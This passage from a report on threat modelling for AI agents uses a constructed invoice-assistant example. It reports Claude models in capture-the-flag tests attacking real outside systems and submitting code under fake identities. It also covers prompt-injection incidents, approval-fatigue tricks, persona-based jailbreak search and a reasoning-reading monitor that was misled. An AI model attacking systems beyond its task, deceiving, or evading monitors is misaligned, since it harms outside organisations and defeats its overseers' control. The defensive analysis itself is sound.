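Taken literally, this means that the catalogue is complete, but the formula gives the same answer whenever the second list adds nothing, because *n*₂ and *m* are then equal and cancel out. If STRIDE-GPT had found only five of the 48 threats, the answer would still have been 48. A common correction for small samples, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1, also gives 48.

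Using the 124 rows as *n*₂ would raise the estimate to 186, but this would be wrong because rows and catalogue threats are different units. Many rows also probably repeat one another, since the five runs described very similar systems.

The estimate therefore depends entirely on the decision that no row was new. If stricter reviewers had found four new threats among the rows, *n*₂ would have been 36 and the estimate 54, two more than the 52 threats the analyses would have found between them. Even 54 would probably be too low, because the shared description made both analyses likely to find the same threats and miss the same ones.

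The study of the small company shows how much the formula can underestimate the total when methods share blind spots. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI found the same four OWASP categories. Applied to those categories, the formula gives 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, which would mean that the methods had missed none. But five more categories on OWASP's list applied to the system.

Software engineers have more experience with capture-recapture. They have used it in inspections, where several people read the same document or code and list its faults, to decide whether another round is worthwhile. Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested several versions on real inspection data in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000). With too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. The researchers recommended a version that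 allows for some faults being easier to find than others.

This is discouraging for threat modelling, where two lists are often all a team has. Threats are also harder to match than inspection faults. Inspectors can usually point to a fault on a particular page, while two descriptions of a threat may differ in the adversary, the route or the effect. A team can still use the formula as a rough warning, though a large overlap is no reason to stop looking. If two careful lists barely overlap, there are probably more threats to find, unless the analysts were looking for different things.

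### Learning from the unmatched threats

The joinery firm will learn more by asking why each of the 12 unmatched threats is on only one list. If the consultant with the cards missed the poisoned memory because nobody had explained that the assistant updates suppliers' details by itself, the firm should correct the description it gives to analysts, and both consultants should recheck anything that depends on the memory. If the other consultant missed the bookkeeper's suspicious partner because the data-flow diagram showed only software, the method caused the gap, and the firm could add the people who can reach each device.

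A third threat might be missing because a consultant thought of it and dismissed it. The firm can find this out only if the consultants keep their rejected ideas. For example, one of them may have crossed out an attack through the payment server because the server's maker seemed trustworthy, and the owner ought to see that judgement.

The consultants should hand in their lists before they talk to each other, because otherwise the overlap will partly reflect their conversation. The firm should also decide how to match threats before anyone sees the results. A sensible rule is to count two threats as the same only if they use the same route, require the same access and have the same fix. Under this rule, a false account number from an email and one from a website are separate threats, even though locking the account numbers would stop both. Someone who wrote neither list should do the matching.

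If the owner drew the diagram that both consultants used, somebody should check it against the assistant's actual settings, because a tool the owner forgot to draw will probably be missing from both lists.

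## Testing a taxonomy against incidents and red-team findings

Two consultants who work from the same faulty diagram will probably miss the same threats, but an attacker isn't limited by the diagram. The second outside check on a taxonomy is therefore to try to classify attacks that its makers had not seen when they built it. These attacks can come from incident reports or from red teams, which attack a system with its owner's agreement to find its weaknesses.

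### Holding cases back

Machine-learning researchers test a model on examples that they kept out of its training data, because a model can do well on familiar examples by memorising them. Taxonomies have a similar problem. The makers drew the classes around the cases they knew, so those cases are almost bound to fit. A fair test takes six steps:

1. Set some cases aside before building the taxonomy, or collect cases from after its release. Somebody other than the builders should choose them, so that nobody leaves out the awkward ones.
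2. Write down the definitions and leave them alone until the coding is over.
3. Give the same case files to two coders, who work separately.
4. Let the coders answer "none of these" and, as a separate answer, "unknown".
5. Record every disagreement, every leftover and every forced fit, meaning a case that a coder could place only by stretching a definition.
6. Decide whether to add, split or redefine a class.

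Coders answer "unknown" when the file lacks a fact, such as the thief's motive, and "none of these" when the facts are clear but no class fits them. Without "none of these", they have to assign a class even when none fits, so the taxonomy can't fail the test. They also need to record forced fits separately, because these otherwise count as successes in the totals.

An incident or red-team finding that fits no existing class justifies a new one if it points to an attack route or a defence that the existing classes would not have led analysts to consider. It makes sense to split a class when its members need different defences, as thieves with stolen passwords and dishonest employees do. If coders agree on the facts of a case but not on its class, the definition is probably at fault, and adding a class would give them more to disagree about. A revised taxonomy needs to be tested on new cases,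 because the old ones shaped the revision.

### Microsoft's seven additions

Microsoft has been listing the ways AI systems fail since 2019. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), its work with MITRE and 11 other organisations in 2020 grew into ATLAS. The company's AI Red Team published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. The taxonomy was largely a forecast, because the team based it on interviews, threat-modelling exercises and some early experience.

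A Microsoft team released version 2.0 of its taxonomy of agent failure modes in June 2026, after twelve months of attacking deployed agents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes seven new categories.

| New category | What goes wrong | What version 1.0 lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside component carries plain-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour | A category for a route that opened when agents began reading tool definitions from outside registries |
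| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect its final goal | A distinction between taking over an agent and redirecting it |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent exaggerates its identity or permissions, and another agent believes it | Microsoft names no specific gap |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Something on the screen looks harmless to people but instructs the agent | Any real precedent |
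| Session context contamination | Information planted early biases later steps, and no single step sets off an alarm | Microsoft names no specific gap |
| MCP and plug-in abuse | A tool description or server misleads the agent, or one server overrides another | Coverage of protocols that became standard later |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or what triggers an approval request | Microsoft names no specific gap |

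Several gaps opened because the technology changed. OpenClaw came out in January 2026, and people created more than 2,100 agents with it within 48 hours. Its plug-in marketplace contained 336 malicious plug-ins, some of which posed as trading bots and stole credentials. MCP became the usual way to connect tools, and its software had 99 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 2025. Agents that operate a screen, as a person would, also moved from research into products.

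Goal hijacking was missing because version 1.0's broad category for compromised agents obscured the fact that an attacker can redirect a task without taking over the agent. Capability disclosure became more serious as agents gained tools, because knowing an agent's tools helps an attacker plan an attack, while a chatbot's leaked instructions mostly embarrass its owner. In many of the red team's most damaging attacks, the attackers first extracted details of the agent's tools, often just by asking.

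Red teamers exploited ways around human approval more consistently than any other weakness, and version 1.0 already included these methods. They wore people down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too small to need review. The joinery firm in the constructed example has already had a mild form of this fatigue. It stopped confirming payments to known suppliers because its bookkeeper was tired of the screens. Microsoft recommends building approval requests from the tool call itself, not from the agent's description of it. For the invoice assistant, that means copying the account number on the screen directly from the payment order.

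The same team wrote the taxonomy, attacked the systems and decided what was missing, so the revision was not a hold-back test. The revision describes frequencies in words such as "very high" rather than counts. It reports that some predictions proved false but does not identify them, and it mentions no removed categories. Two of the added categories overlap, because a misleading tool description from an outside MCP server fits both supply chain compromise and MCP abuse. Independent coders would probably have disagreed about such cases, which would have let the team settle the boundary before publication.

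None of the seven additions requires a new adversary role, because tool suppliers, content authors, malicious users and compromised agents could carry out all of them. Roles defined by an adversary's position may therefore go out of date more slowly than lists of attacks, though they are also broader, so new attacks are more likely to fit them.

### One class for each attack

In *Agents of Chaos*, a November 2026 review of malicious attacks on agents, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues coded their cases more formally. They screened 186 sources, kept 98 and extracted 284 "atomic" attacks. They counted two descriptions as separate attacks if the mechanism or attack surface differed, or if a difference in the attacker's access, the delivery, the entry point, the trigger or an essential target changed the process. They did not count an attack as new if only the wording or the victim model differed.

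Each attack belongs to exactly one primary class, which depends on the mechanism that decides whether it works.

| Primary class | Attacks | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | 70 | 21 |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 38 |
| Agent skills and supply-chain attacks | 51 | 17 |
| Poisoning of memory or retrieved documents | 34 | 21 |
| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | 24 | 10 |
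| Backdoors with a trigger | 19 | 14 |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | 12 |
| Manipulation of goals, tasks and planning | 11 | 4 |

Other fields record the attacker's access and objective, the delivery channel, the point of entry, the trigger, the damage and whether the effect lasts. Some can take several values. There is no field for motivation.

Truong-Le and colleagues describe two coders who disagreed about how to classify a backdoored model that behaves normally until a trigger appears while it is using a tool. One filed the case as a tool attack because the harm became visible during tool use, and the other filed it as a backdoor. A resolver, who settled disagreements by fixed rules, chose the backdoor because the tool was working properly and only provided an opportunity for the hidden behaviour to appear.

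The two coders chose the same class for 125 of the 159 attacks they could compare, or 78.6 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected if each coder assigned classes at random in their usual proportions. The published kappa of 0.75 implies that *e* was about 0.14. The coders agreed much less often, 41 per cent of the time, on which component a safeguard protects.

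The two coders also disagreed about what counted as an attack. One recorded 280 attacks and the other 251, with only 164 in common. Of the 367 different records (280 + 251 − 164), both coders found and identically classified only 125, or 34 per cent. This figure exaggerates the disagreement, because one coder may have split an attack that the other kept whole. But the mismatch is a good reason to settle the list of cases before anyone classifies them, as the resolver did.

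Truong-Le and colleagues assigned each of the 284 attacks to one of eight classes. This is weak evidence of coverage, because they built the classes from the same attacks and their rules required every attack to be given a class. Their search stopped in July 2026, so any later attack can be used to test the taxonomy.

### What a single class hides

An incident at Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, shows the drawback of the rule. In December 2025 the company set up an agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on GitHub, a code-sharing site. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the agent could run commands, so instructions in a report's title could make it run an attacker's code. That code could tamper with stored files used by the nightly job that published new versions, which gave it a way to get the job's credentials.

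Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until Khan published it on 9 February. The company then removed the agent within half an hour, but deleted the wrong publishing credential and left the exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used the exposed credential to release a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. The release stayed up for about eight hours.

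The attack path begins with prompt injection, continues with code execution by a coding agent, and ends in the software supply chain. Each stage is a separate class in Truong-Le and colleagues' taxonomy, so a resolver who treated the incident as one attack would have to pick one of the three. The resolver could instead split the incident, but under the taxonomy's rules, passing through several stages does not by itself justify a split.

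If ten incidents follow the same path and coders file all ten under supply chain, a table of classes will show no prompt injection, even though preventing the injection would have stopped all ten. The other fields preserve much of the missing information, so readers who see only the totals lose the most.

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, avoid the choice by allowing a threat several labels in each of four categories: the parts of the system it affects, the trust boundaries it crosses, the security properties it violates and the architectures in which researchers have tested it. These labels would cover every part of Cline's incident, but they have no order, so they wouldn't show that the injection came first. For compound incidents, a firm does best to list the steps in order and classify each one separately.

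### Four attacks on deployed agents

The three other cases below differ from Cline's in who was behind them and how much anyone knows about it.

In July 2025 an intruder added a malicious prompt to Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to a credential with excessive permissions, which let the intruder change the public source code. The change went out in an official release but failed to run because of a syntax error. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) repeats the account of a person who claimed responsibility and said they received administrator credentials "on a silver platter". Johnivan's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (2025) says the intruder reportedly wanted to warn users about poor security.

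In May 2026 a user of the social network X obtained cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to the chatbot Grok. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* reports that the user asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it to Bankrbot, a trading agent. The message ordered a transfer of 3 billion tokens, and Bankrbot carried it out. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the tokens' value at $150,000 to $200,000. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that the user had first sent the wallet a digital membership pass, which apparently widened its transfer privileges. The original message has disappeared, so reporters could not check its wording.

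The last case involves ordinary companies. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 prompts from 31 companies in links to AI assistants. The links were behind buttons typically labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, and their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

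| | Amazon Q | Cline | Grok and Bankrbot | Summary buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Outsider who got into the supplier's code; identity unconfirmed | Unknown, possibly more than one | A user of X | 31 legitimate companies |
| Goal | A wiping prompt in users' assistants; intent to cause damage unclear | Unknown beyond installing OpenClaw | Tokens | A lasting place among the assistant's trusted sources |
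| Motivation | Reportedly to expose poor security | Unknown | Probably gain, but some linked funds were later returned or converted | Commercial gain |
| Tools | Enough skill to change the source code | Ability to publish a package; other skills unknown | An X account, Morse code and a membership pass | Free, ready-made code |
| Needs | An over-powerful credential and a release that nobody checked properly | A stolen credential that still worked | Grok to relay the order, Bankrbot to obey it and a wallet with wide permissions | A click, and an assistant that saves the instruction |

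The needs row has the fewest gaps because the companies could examine their own systems. Motivation is the least certain, since it depends on what an unidentified person says or on what happened to the money. Cline's row of unknowns also doesn't show that the number of people involved is uncertain. Khan says in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database that the tests were run on a copy of Cline's repository. Whoever published the false release may have stolen the credential themselves or got it from somebody else.

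### Trying the cases on the joinery firm's taxonomy

The firm's constructed taxonomy is based on six adversaries and covers three channels (email, chat window and tool server), two goals (payment and information) and three motivations (gain, grudge and control). Its fourth attribute, knowledge of the payment rule, applies only to this firm. The real cases provide a small held-out test because none of them influenced the taxonomy.

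*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoice fraud that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails, sent mostly to financial controllers, demanded about $88,000 and contained invisible instructions for any agent that read them. It is unclear whether an agent obeyed. In December, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Alibaba's cloud service had sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this an anti-abuse measure and promised to stop.

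| Case | Channel | Goal | Main motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | Email | Payment | Gain |
| Grok and Bankrbot | Chat window (forced) | Payment | Gain, probably |
| Summary buttons | Chat window (forced) | None of these | Gain |
| Amazon Q | None of these | None of these | None of these, if the report is right |
| Cline | None of these | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alibaba Cloud | None of these | Information | None of these |

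Only the invoice fraud fits the taxonomy well, and the firm had already imagined a very similar attack. The summary buttons fit poorly because their text reaches the assistant as though the bookkeeper had typed it, although the company that wrote it never uses the chat window. The firm should redefine that channel to separate text the bookkeeper types from text that a link enters for them. The timber merchant example had already shown the need for web pages as a channel and favourable recommendations as a goal. The firm should now also add updates to the assistant's software as a channel and damage as a goal.

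The unknown goal and motivation in the Cline case don't justify changing the taxonomy. The Alibaba Cloud case is harder to decide. A service that tries to protect itself from abusive agents isn't a criminal, and it may not regard the agent's owner as a victim. But its request for private data is still against the owner's interests, and the firm would defend against it as it would against a hostile web page. The firm therefore needs only a new motivation, such as self-protection, and not a new role.

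The two latest cases are easier to classify with Truong-Le and colleagues' attack classes. The invoice fraud and Alibaba Cloud's requests are both prompt injection, regardless of who sends them or why.

### Generated personas as a search

Incidents reveal adversaries missing from the taxonomy only after somebody has attacked. A red team can look for them earlier by having a language model invent many attackers and then act as each one against a test system. Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, tried a version of this on a chat model. Their personas included students, professionals and openly malicious people, each with an invented background.

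The baseline was TAP, an existing program in which one model writes prompts, another scores the answers, and the best prompts are repeatedly improved. The personas ran parallel searches of the same kind. Each persona rephrased a forbidden request to fit its story and received two strategies from a list of twelve, such as role play or persuasion. The test used 50 harmful requests.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacking model, the success rate rose from about 58 to 97 per cent of requests, and the number of successful prompts per request rose from 0.72 to 2.98. Across five attacking models, the number of successful prompts grew roughly two- to sixfold. Morasso and colleagues describe this gain as "2-6× more diverse prompts", but it is a count of successful prompts, which could all use the same trick.

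Their better measure of variety is how evenly the successful prompts were spread over the strategies. They used a chi-square statistic:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

*O* is the observed count for a strategy and *E* is the count it would have if all strategies were equally common. An even spread gives zero. TAP, which relied heavily on role play, averaged 6.38, and the persona-based method averaged 1.87. Part of the improvement may come from assigning different strategies, because the 1.87 is for the complete method, not the personas alone. In a separate comparison, strategies mainly raised the success rate, while personas mainly produced more successful prompts.

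The spread across the predefined strategies did become more even, but a model sorted each successful prompt into those strategies, so it would probably have filed an entirely new strategy under an existing heading. The personas also changed only who the attacker claimed to be and how the request sounded, while the 50 underlying requests stayed the same.

The personas used more queries per request than TAP with every attacking model, but which method needed fewer queries per successful prompt depended on the model. With Llama 3.3 70B, TAP needed about 78 queries for each successful prompt and the personas about 30. With the smaller Granite 3.3 8B, TAP needed about 35 and the personas about 85. Morasso and colleagues suggest that small models stop producing new ideas and repeat earlier ones.

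A red team looking for adversaries missing from an agent's taxonomy would have to let its model-written personas choose their own goals, and vary what each persona can reach, such as a mailbox, a website or an unlocked laptop. It should use a copy of the system with no real money or data. People would then sort the successful attacks into the taxonomy's classes, with "none of these" as an option, and count the new classes of adversary rather than the number of successful prompts. The model that writes the personas still limits the search, because it may never suggest a kind of person who seldom appears in its training data.

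### The chance that the next case is new

After coding a set of cases, a firm may want to know how likely the next one is to need a new class. I. J. Good published an estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If *N* is the number of cases and *f*₁ is the number of classes with exactly one case, then

P(next case is new) ≈ *f*₁ / *N*

The reasoning resembles a hold-back test repeated *N* times. Each repetition removes a different case and checks whether any remaining case belongs to the same class. The check fails only when the removed case is the sole member of its class, which happens in *f*₁ of the *N* repetitions.

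In a constructed example, the joinery firm's trade association collects 40 attacks on small firms' payment assistants.

| Adversary | Cases |
|---|---|
| Stranger who sends email | 19 |
| Thief in a supplier's real mailbox | 9 |
| Dishonest employee | 6 |
| Supplier with a manipulative website | 3 |
| Former employee | 1 |
| Technician at a tool supplier | 1 |
| Suspicious partner | 1 |

Three classes have one case each, so the estimate is 3 / 40, or 7.5 per cent. The chance that at least one of the next ten cases is new is then

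1 − 0.925¹⁰ ≈ 0.54

Seven classes that had covered every case so far would thus have a slightly better than even chance of failing within ten more.

The estimate depends on how finely the association divides attackers into classes. If it merged the last three classes into "people with inside knowledge or access", no class would have exactly one case and the estimate would fall to zero, even though the attackers were the same. Truong-Le and colleagues' taxonomy also gives zero (0 / 284), because its smallest class has 11 attacks.

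Good's estimate also assumes that the cases are independent random draws from a population that stays the same, but incident reports are not random. A firm that loses £4,800 to a stranger may warn its trade association, but a bookkeeper whose partner reads the assistant's messages probably won't. If victims never report such cases, the estimate gives only the chance that the next *reported* case is new. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their counts reflect what people have written about, not how often attacks happen.

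They also point out that several attacks from one source aren't independent. The summary buttons are an example, because Microsoft traced them to freely available tools made for the purpose. If the association added those 31 companies to the constructed example as 31 separate cases of manipulative suppliers, the estimate would drop from 7.5 per cent to 3 / 71, or 4.2 per cent. Counting them as one campaign would lower it only to 3 / 41, or 7.3 per cent.

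Adversaries also change their methods. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that the false Cline release appeared eight days after Khan published the flaw. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). A month later, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Defences also prompt changes in method. If small firms lock their account numbers, the strangers who made up nearly half the association's cases will try something else, and the old proportions will no longer be accurate.

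A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is weak reassurance. The association can partly allow for change by keeping its cases in date order. If the former employee and the technician both turned up among the last ten cases, then two of those ten, or 20 per cent, were new when they arrived, well above the 7.5 per cent for the whole set. Ten cases are too few for a precise figure, but if the share stayed that high over the next ten, the association should revise its classes.

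## Threats with no hostile adversary

The trade association's 40 constructed cases are all attacks, so even a perfect set of classes for them would leave out losses that nobody intended. A bookkeeper in a hurry can approve the wrong bill, and a technician can leave a test system connected to the internet. Two companies' agents can each work properly and together cause a double payment. An agent can also do harm by pursuing its task too far or by making an ordinary mistake. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a model's hallucination can cause a wrong tool call and then affect later steps.

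W3C defines a threat without mentioning an attacker and uses the word "attack" even for some unintentional events. It also advises designers to ask what would happen if each assumption were false. Adversary taxonomies and many lists of agent failures are narrower. For example, all seven categories that Microsoft added in its revised taxonomy are things an attacker could exploit.

### Claude models outside their tests

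On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched the records of 141,006 of its own security tests for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents, and a longer assessment by Anthropic in September added a fourth.

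In each case a model was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had left the machines connected to the internet. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

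| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
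| Internal research model | Got into an unrelated company's system | Stopped after concluding that the system was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

Anthropic's judgement of the models grew harsher between July and September. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models arguably had good reason to think everything was simulated. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models. The September assessment calls these faults biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, meaning that it keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm.

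The best evidence of bias comes from Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence of real systems in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task.

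A separate incident suggests that the misconfiguration does not explain everything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its own capture-the-flag test. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model used fake identities to submit malicious code. According to The Record, AISI said its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree", but it also saw signs of potentially deceptive behaviour.

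### Why no adversary role fits

These incidents involved no external attacker, since no outsider was trying to get in. Instead, the test harmed organisations that had nothing to do with it. The testers were not malicious users either. They told the models to break into a simulated target and believed that nothing else was within reach. Irregular supplied a faulty environment but meant no harm, and nobody had taken control of the models. An analyst who followed the AP2 rule and looked for the person behind the agent would find only people running a safety test.

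The four fields of an adversary profile fare a little better. Here they are for Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test.

| Field | What an analyst could enter |
|---|---|
| Goal | The flag, which the testers had assigned |
| Motivation | Nothing that anyone has established |
| Tools | The model's hacking ability, without the usual safeguards |
| Needs | A working internet connection, no stated limit on targets, and nobody watching the run |

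The needs are as useful here as they were for Denise, the joinery firm's fictional former bookkeeper. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand, monitoring the logs during the test, and stating which systems are in scope could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. These measures correspond closely to that row, and none of them requires a culprit.

### Three possible responses

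A team can add non-hostile roles to its taxonomy, as Intel did with its untrained and reckless employees, so that it has only one list to work through. But a role has to belong to somebody, and the open connection came from a misunderstanding between two companies. Listing a "careless technician" would suggest retraining a person, when a simple test of the connection before each run would have been more reliable. Roles also don't help when the threat comes from the interaction of two agents that each do exactly what their makers intended.

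A team can instead count the model as an adversary, although the usual definition covers only people and organisations. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, comes close to this. Its threat model concerns harm from the company's own model, and it assesses capabilities such as secret keeping much as a profile lists an adversary's tools. This approach would benefit the joinery firm by leading it to set stricter limits. If the firm distrusted its assistant, it would have the bank enforce the daily cap on payments, because a cap written into the prompt works only if the assistant obeys it.

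Treating the model as an adversary makes the list of threats harder to rank. The invoice assistant can already read the mail, edit its memory and pay bills, so it could carry out nearly every threat in the catalogue. Blaming the model can also distract from decisions that people made, such as running a test without watching it.

The remaining choice is to keep the taxonomy for hostile people and use a method designed for accidents to find everything else. This takes more time, perhaps a second afternoon for a small firm, and each analysis may identify only part of some threats. The threat involving the $80 camera in the AP2 demonstration required both a malicious merchant and an innocent change to a prompt. If different people had done the two analyses, each might have found half of that threat and thought it minor.

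For most firms this is still the best choice, as long as both sets of results go into one catalogue. A firm can also adopt the strict limits it would want for a hostile assistant without deciding whether its own assistant is hostile.

### Whether the model has goals

Saying that a model has goals is useful because it helps predict what the model will do. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run, most of them attempts to get its package into the library. Whenever one way failed, it tried another. When researchers later replayed parts of the run with a safeguard that blocked dangerous actions, the model often tried something similar by a different route. "It is trying to get the flag" predicts this behaviour much better than a list of faulty components does. It also helps designers see why they should guard the outcome, since blocking a single path won't be enough.

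However, the goal came from the prompt, and the model's pursuit of it depended on details that shouldn't matter to an agent with a settled aim. At points where the model was about to do harm, Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns came between them.

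It is also unclear what the model believed. A model that cares about outsiders but thinks they are simulated will act like one that doesn't care, so nobody can infer its goal from its actions without knowing its belief. Anthropic tried to separate the two by adding evidence that the internet was real. In replays from one point in the run, this raised the share in which Mythos 5 said its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went on to act outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the evidence. That looks like indifference, but when a line in its input stated that the system was live and not a replica, the model never continued by the same route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

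In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models had written. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

Part of the dispute is about the word "goal". It can mean the result that an agent's behaviour steers towards during a task. Mythos 5 plainly had a goal in this sense, which is enough to justify limits on tools. The word can also mean a lasting aim that the model would carry from one task to the next. A designer who suspected such an aim would have to plan for an agent that behaves well until it has an opportunity to act on it. Anthropic's four incidents provide no evidence of a lasting aim. The fake identities in the AISI test don't establish one either, since deceit can serve an assigned task, but they do show that it is unsafe to assume an agent will pursue its task openly.

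### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system and works upwards. Engineers use it for aircraft, cars and medical devices. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, carried it out in these steps:

1. Divide the system into parts.
2. Write down what each part is for.
3. List the ways each part could fail, with the causes and effects.
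4. Score each failure.
5. Choose measures to prevent the failure or limit the damage.

The score is a risk priority number:

RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

*S* is the severity of the effect, *O* is how likely the failure is to occur and *D* is how hard it is to detect. Each is rated from 1 to 5, so their product ranges from 1 to 125. Sulaman and colleagues' published scale for *D* is reversed, giving 5 to causes that existing checks will almost certainly catch. That would rank the most easily detected problems higher, so the usual scale, where 5 means hardest to detect, is better.

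The table applies FMEA to four parts of the invoice assistant. The ratings are invented.

| Part | Possible failure | *S* | *O* | *D* | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment reader | Misses a decimal point, so a bill for £480.00 becomes £48,000 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Memory | Confuses two suppliers with similar names | 3 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Payment server | Confirms a payment so late that the assistant sends it again | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
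| Log | Records a payment but not the email that led to it | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

Working through the parts this way makes a team consider dull components such as the log. The scores are less helpful, because multiplication lets frequent small problems outrank rare disasters. The incomplete log, for example, gets five times the priority of an error that could bankrupt the firm.

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, avoid this by using severity to determine what people must look at. They adapted failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to sort warnings from an early-stage agent that processes audit documents. Over 220 test runs, severity-based rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking.

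Their test also revealed a problem with analysing components one at a time. They had planted errors in some of the documents, but the monitors could not tell those documents from clean ones because faults in how the stages fitted together masked the effects of the planted errors. The test used synthetic documents and a system with known defects, so a mature agent might do better. Still, *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise found that failures rarely stay within one component.

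### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, starts from the losses that people want to avoid. It treats safety as a matter of control, so it can find accidents in which every part works as designed. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four steps:

1. Define the losses, and the hazards (dangerous states of the system) that could lead to them.
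2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that would create a hazard in some circumstances.
4. Work out scenarios that could cause them.

A controller can go wrong in four ways. It may fail to give a necessary command, give a harmful one, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop one too soon or continue it too long. The cause is often a wrong "process model", the controller's representation of what it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer disables the thrusters in mid-air because it wrongly registers that the craft has landed.

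Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, a user adds an appointment at a sexual health clinic that overlaps with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, without any attacker's involvement, mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. To find such cases in advance, the researchers list everyone the agent affects, what each person values and the loss that would violate each value. For privacy, the loss is a leak of private information. They then ask what the agent could do to cause each loss.

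Ordinary software outside the model enforces rules derived from the losses. One rule keeps private details out of emails to people who aren't entitled to them, and another requires an email to every attendee after each change. A program checked a formal model of the system and found the leak when the rules were absent, but no violations when they were in place. That guarantee covers only the cases in the formal model, and it holds only if the appointment has been labelled private.

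STPA can also be used to describe the Claude incidents without judging the models' minds. The unsafe control action is "the agent attacks a system outside the exercise". One cause is a process model in which everything is simulated, and another is poor feedback. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. It flagged only about 1 per cent of what Mythos 5 did, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When given only the actions, it flagged about half. The joinery firm should therefore check payments against the bank's records, not the assistant's explanations.

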